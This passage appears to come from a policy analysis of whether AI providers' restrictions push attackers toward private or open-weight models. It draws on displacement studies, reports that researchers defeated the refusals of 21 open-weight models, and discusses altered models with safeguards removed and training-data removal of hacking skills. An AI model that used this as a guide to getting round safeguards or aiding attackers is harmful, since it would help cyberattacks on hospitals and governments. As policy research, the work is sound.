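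Cisco Talos has similar evidence. In the same month that Talos wrote of state groups moving to private models, Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed prompt logs that Talos had collected from attackers' machines. The attackers were running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, most of which send prompts to a hosted model by default. Both Talos articles can be right, since the groups may be different and Biasini set out to study cloud-based AI. But only Biasini's article presents data, and it describes attackers who were still using hosted services.

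Some reporting suggests the opposite. An article on a Russian security news site is titled *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* ("Hackers are boycotting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini en masse") (Antipov, 2026). A boycott in June is hard to reconcile with four groups using Claude to attack hospitals and governments that same summer, unless different kinds of hackers were involved.

CrowdStrike's sample is also biased, because groups that leave their own systems open to strangers are careless, and careless groups probably don't worry about a provider reading their prompts. A disciplined intelligence service with a private, well-secured model would appear in neither Anthropic's records nor CrowdStrike's. So there is decent evidence that many active attackers remain on closed services, but almost none about the most careful attackers, who have the most to gain from leaving.

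A police force or security company could narrow this gap by recording which AI models are on every machine it seizes, including machines with none. If the share of machines with private models rose after a provider tightened its rules, and rose more among groups the provider had banned, that would be much stronger evidence than Talos's assertion or a list of returning accounts.

### Displacement after age checks and community bans

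Researchers have measured displacement more directly in other parts of the internet, where people leave public traces after they move. Since 2023, many American states have required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Some lawful users object to these checks, as some do to identity checks at AI providers, because they don't want their names attached to what they do.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compares Google searches in each state that passed an age-verification law with those in a weighted mix of other states whose searches had previously followed the same trend. Searches for the largest site that complied with the laws fell by 51 percent. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48.1 percent, and searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 23.6 percent.

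The figures do not show that almost everyone moved. If the complying site began with 1,000 searches and the other with 500, the first lost 510 and the second gained only about 240. The remaining people might have used a third site, typed an address without searching, or stopped. The complying site also blocked visitors from many of these states instead of checking their ages, so part of its 51 percent drop is more like the effect of a shutdown than of users refusing a check.

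Still, the results show substantial movement towards the service with fewer rules. Moving was very easy, because the other site was free, offered much the same thing and took seconds to reach. For a casual user, switching to another closed AI provider is almost as easy, but setting up a private model isn't, so the figures are a better guide to the share of users who leave than to the share who self-host. Many of the VPN users were presumably still visiting the original site, like the Italians who got round the ChatGPT ban.

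Studies of banned communities followed the same accounts before and after a ban, so they can also show how behaviour changed. In 2015 the discussion site Reddit closed several groups for harassment. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) examined members of two of them. More of these accounts than expected stopped posting on Reddit. Those that stayed used at least 80 percent less hate speech, so they did not simply carry on as before in the site's other groups.

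Reddit banned about 2,000 more communities in 2020. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed nearly 17,000 affected users and found that 15.6 percent left Reddit. The rest became 6.6 percent less toxic on average, but about 5 percent of users became more than 70 percent more toxic. The study didn't trace where the users who left Reddit went.

Two other studies did look at where users went. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) examined two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that set up their own websites. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, though members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali, Saeed and colleagues, 2021) found that people who moved to the social network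 Gab after Twitter or Reddit suspended them became more active and more toxic there, but could reach a smaller audience.

A ban can therefore reduce total harm while making the remaining harm harder to see. Suppose 100 people each do one unit of harm on a monitored service. If a ban makes 60 of them give up and the other 40 move to an unmonitored model, where they do 1.5 units each, the total falls from 100 units to 60. A provider that looked only at its own service would wrongly think the total had fallen to zero, and a critic who looked only at the 40 who moved would wrongly think it had risen.

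AI users may respond less favourably to restrictions than forum members do to a ban. When a banned forum moves elsewhere, some members don't follow, so it loses much of its value to those who want an audience. A fraudster who uses a private model to write phishing emails doesn't need other users. But running a strong model requires hardware and some skill, while joining a new forum requires only an email address, so a larger share of casual offenders should give up.

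### Safeguards that stay with a downloaded model

The unaltered models' 19.2 percent compliance rate suggests that the refusals built into a downloaded model stop some people, but a determined user can get past them. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers there and at FAR.AI, a non-profit security group, could defeat the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. Rambhatla, one of the researchers, says in the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that closed models may have similar weaknesses, though their providers can still repair them.

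Websites that distribute altered models could restrict them. Twenty accounts supply nearly 86 percent of the downloads that Sokhansanj counted, so Hugging Face could remove most of the current supply quite quickly. It could not remove copies that people already have, and new accounts could upload the same files. The developer of one alteration tool told NPR that he was already working to keep it available if sites like Hugging Face take altered models down. Removal would probably deter people who are just curious about such models but do little to stop an organised group.

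A developer can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training, so that the model has less harmful knowledge to give even if it never refuses. According to NPR, early research on biological weapons found that this can reduce how often a model gives harmful information. The safeguard doesn't require monitoring users, and a person who wants the missing knowledge has to find it elsewhere and supply it to the model.

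According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model it released in October 2026, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model now fails about twice as often, on 19 percent of the test instead of 9.5 percent. That could make a real difference to an attack in which many steps all have to work.

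But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33 percent. Without the removal, the new model would have improved by 57.5 points, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Someone who wanted a private model for hacking would still gain a great deal by upgrading. One likely reason the removal didn't have a larger effect is that attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, so a developer can't remove all of the model's hacking ability without making it worse at ordinary programming. Information about making a particular pathogen is probably easier to separate from the rest of biology.

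Removing more of the model's hacking skill would also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, whose investigators needed a model that understood attack code. A hosted service can give a verified security team abilities that it withholds from strangers. Everyone who downloads a model gets the same weights, so Moonshot had to choose one level of hacking skill for all of them. Attackers who find that level too low can use another developer's open-weight model, so the protection depends on the least careful developer whose model is close to the best.
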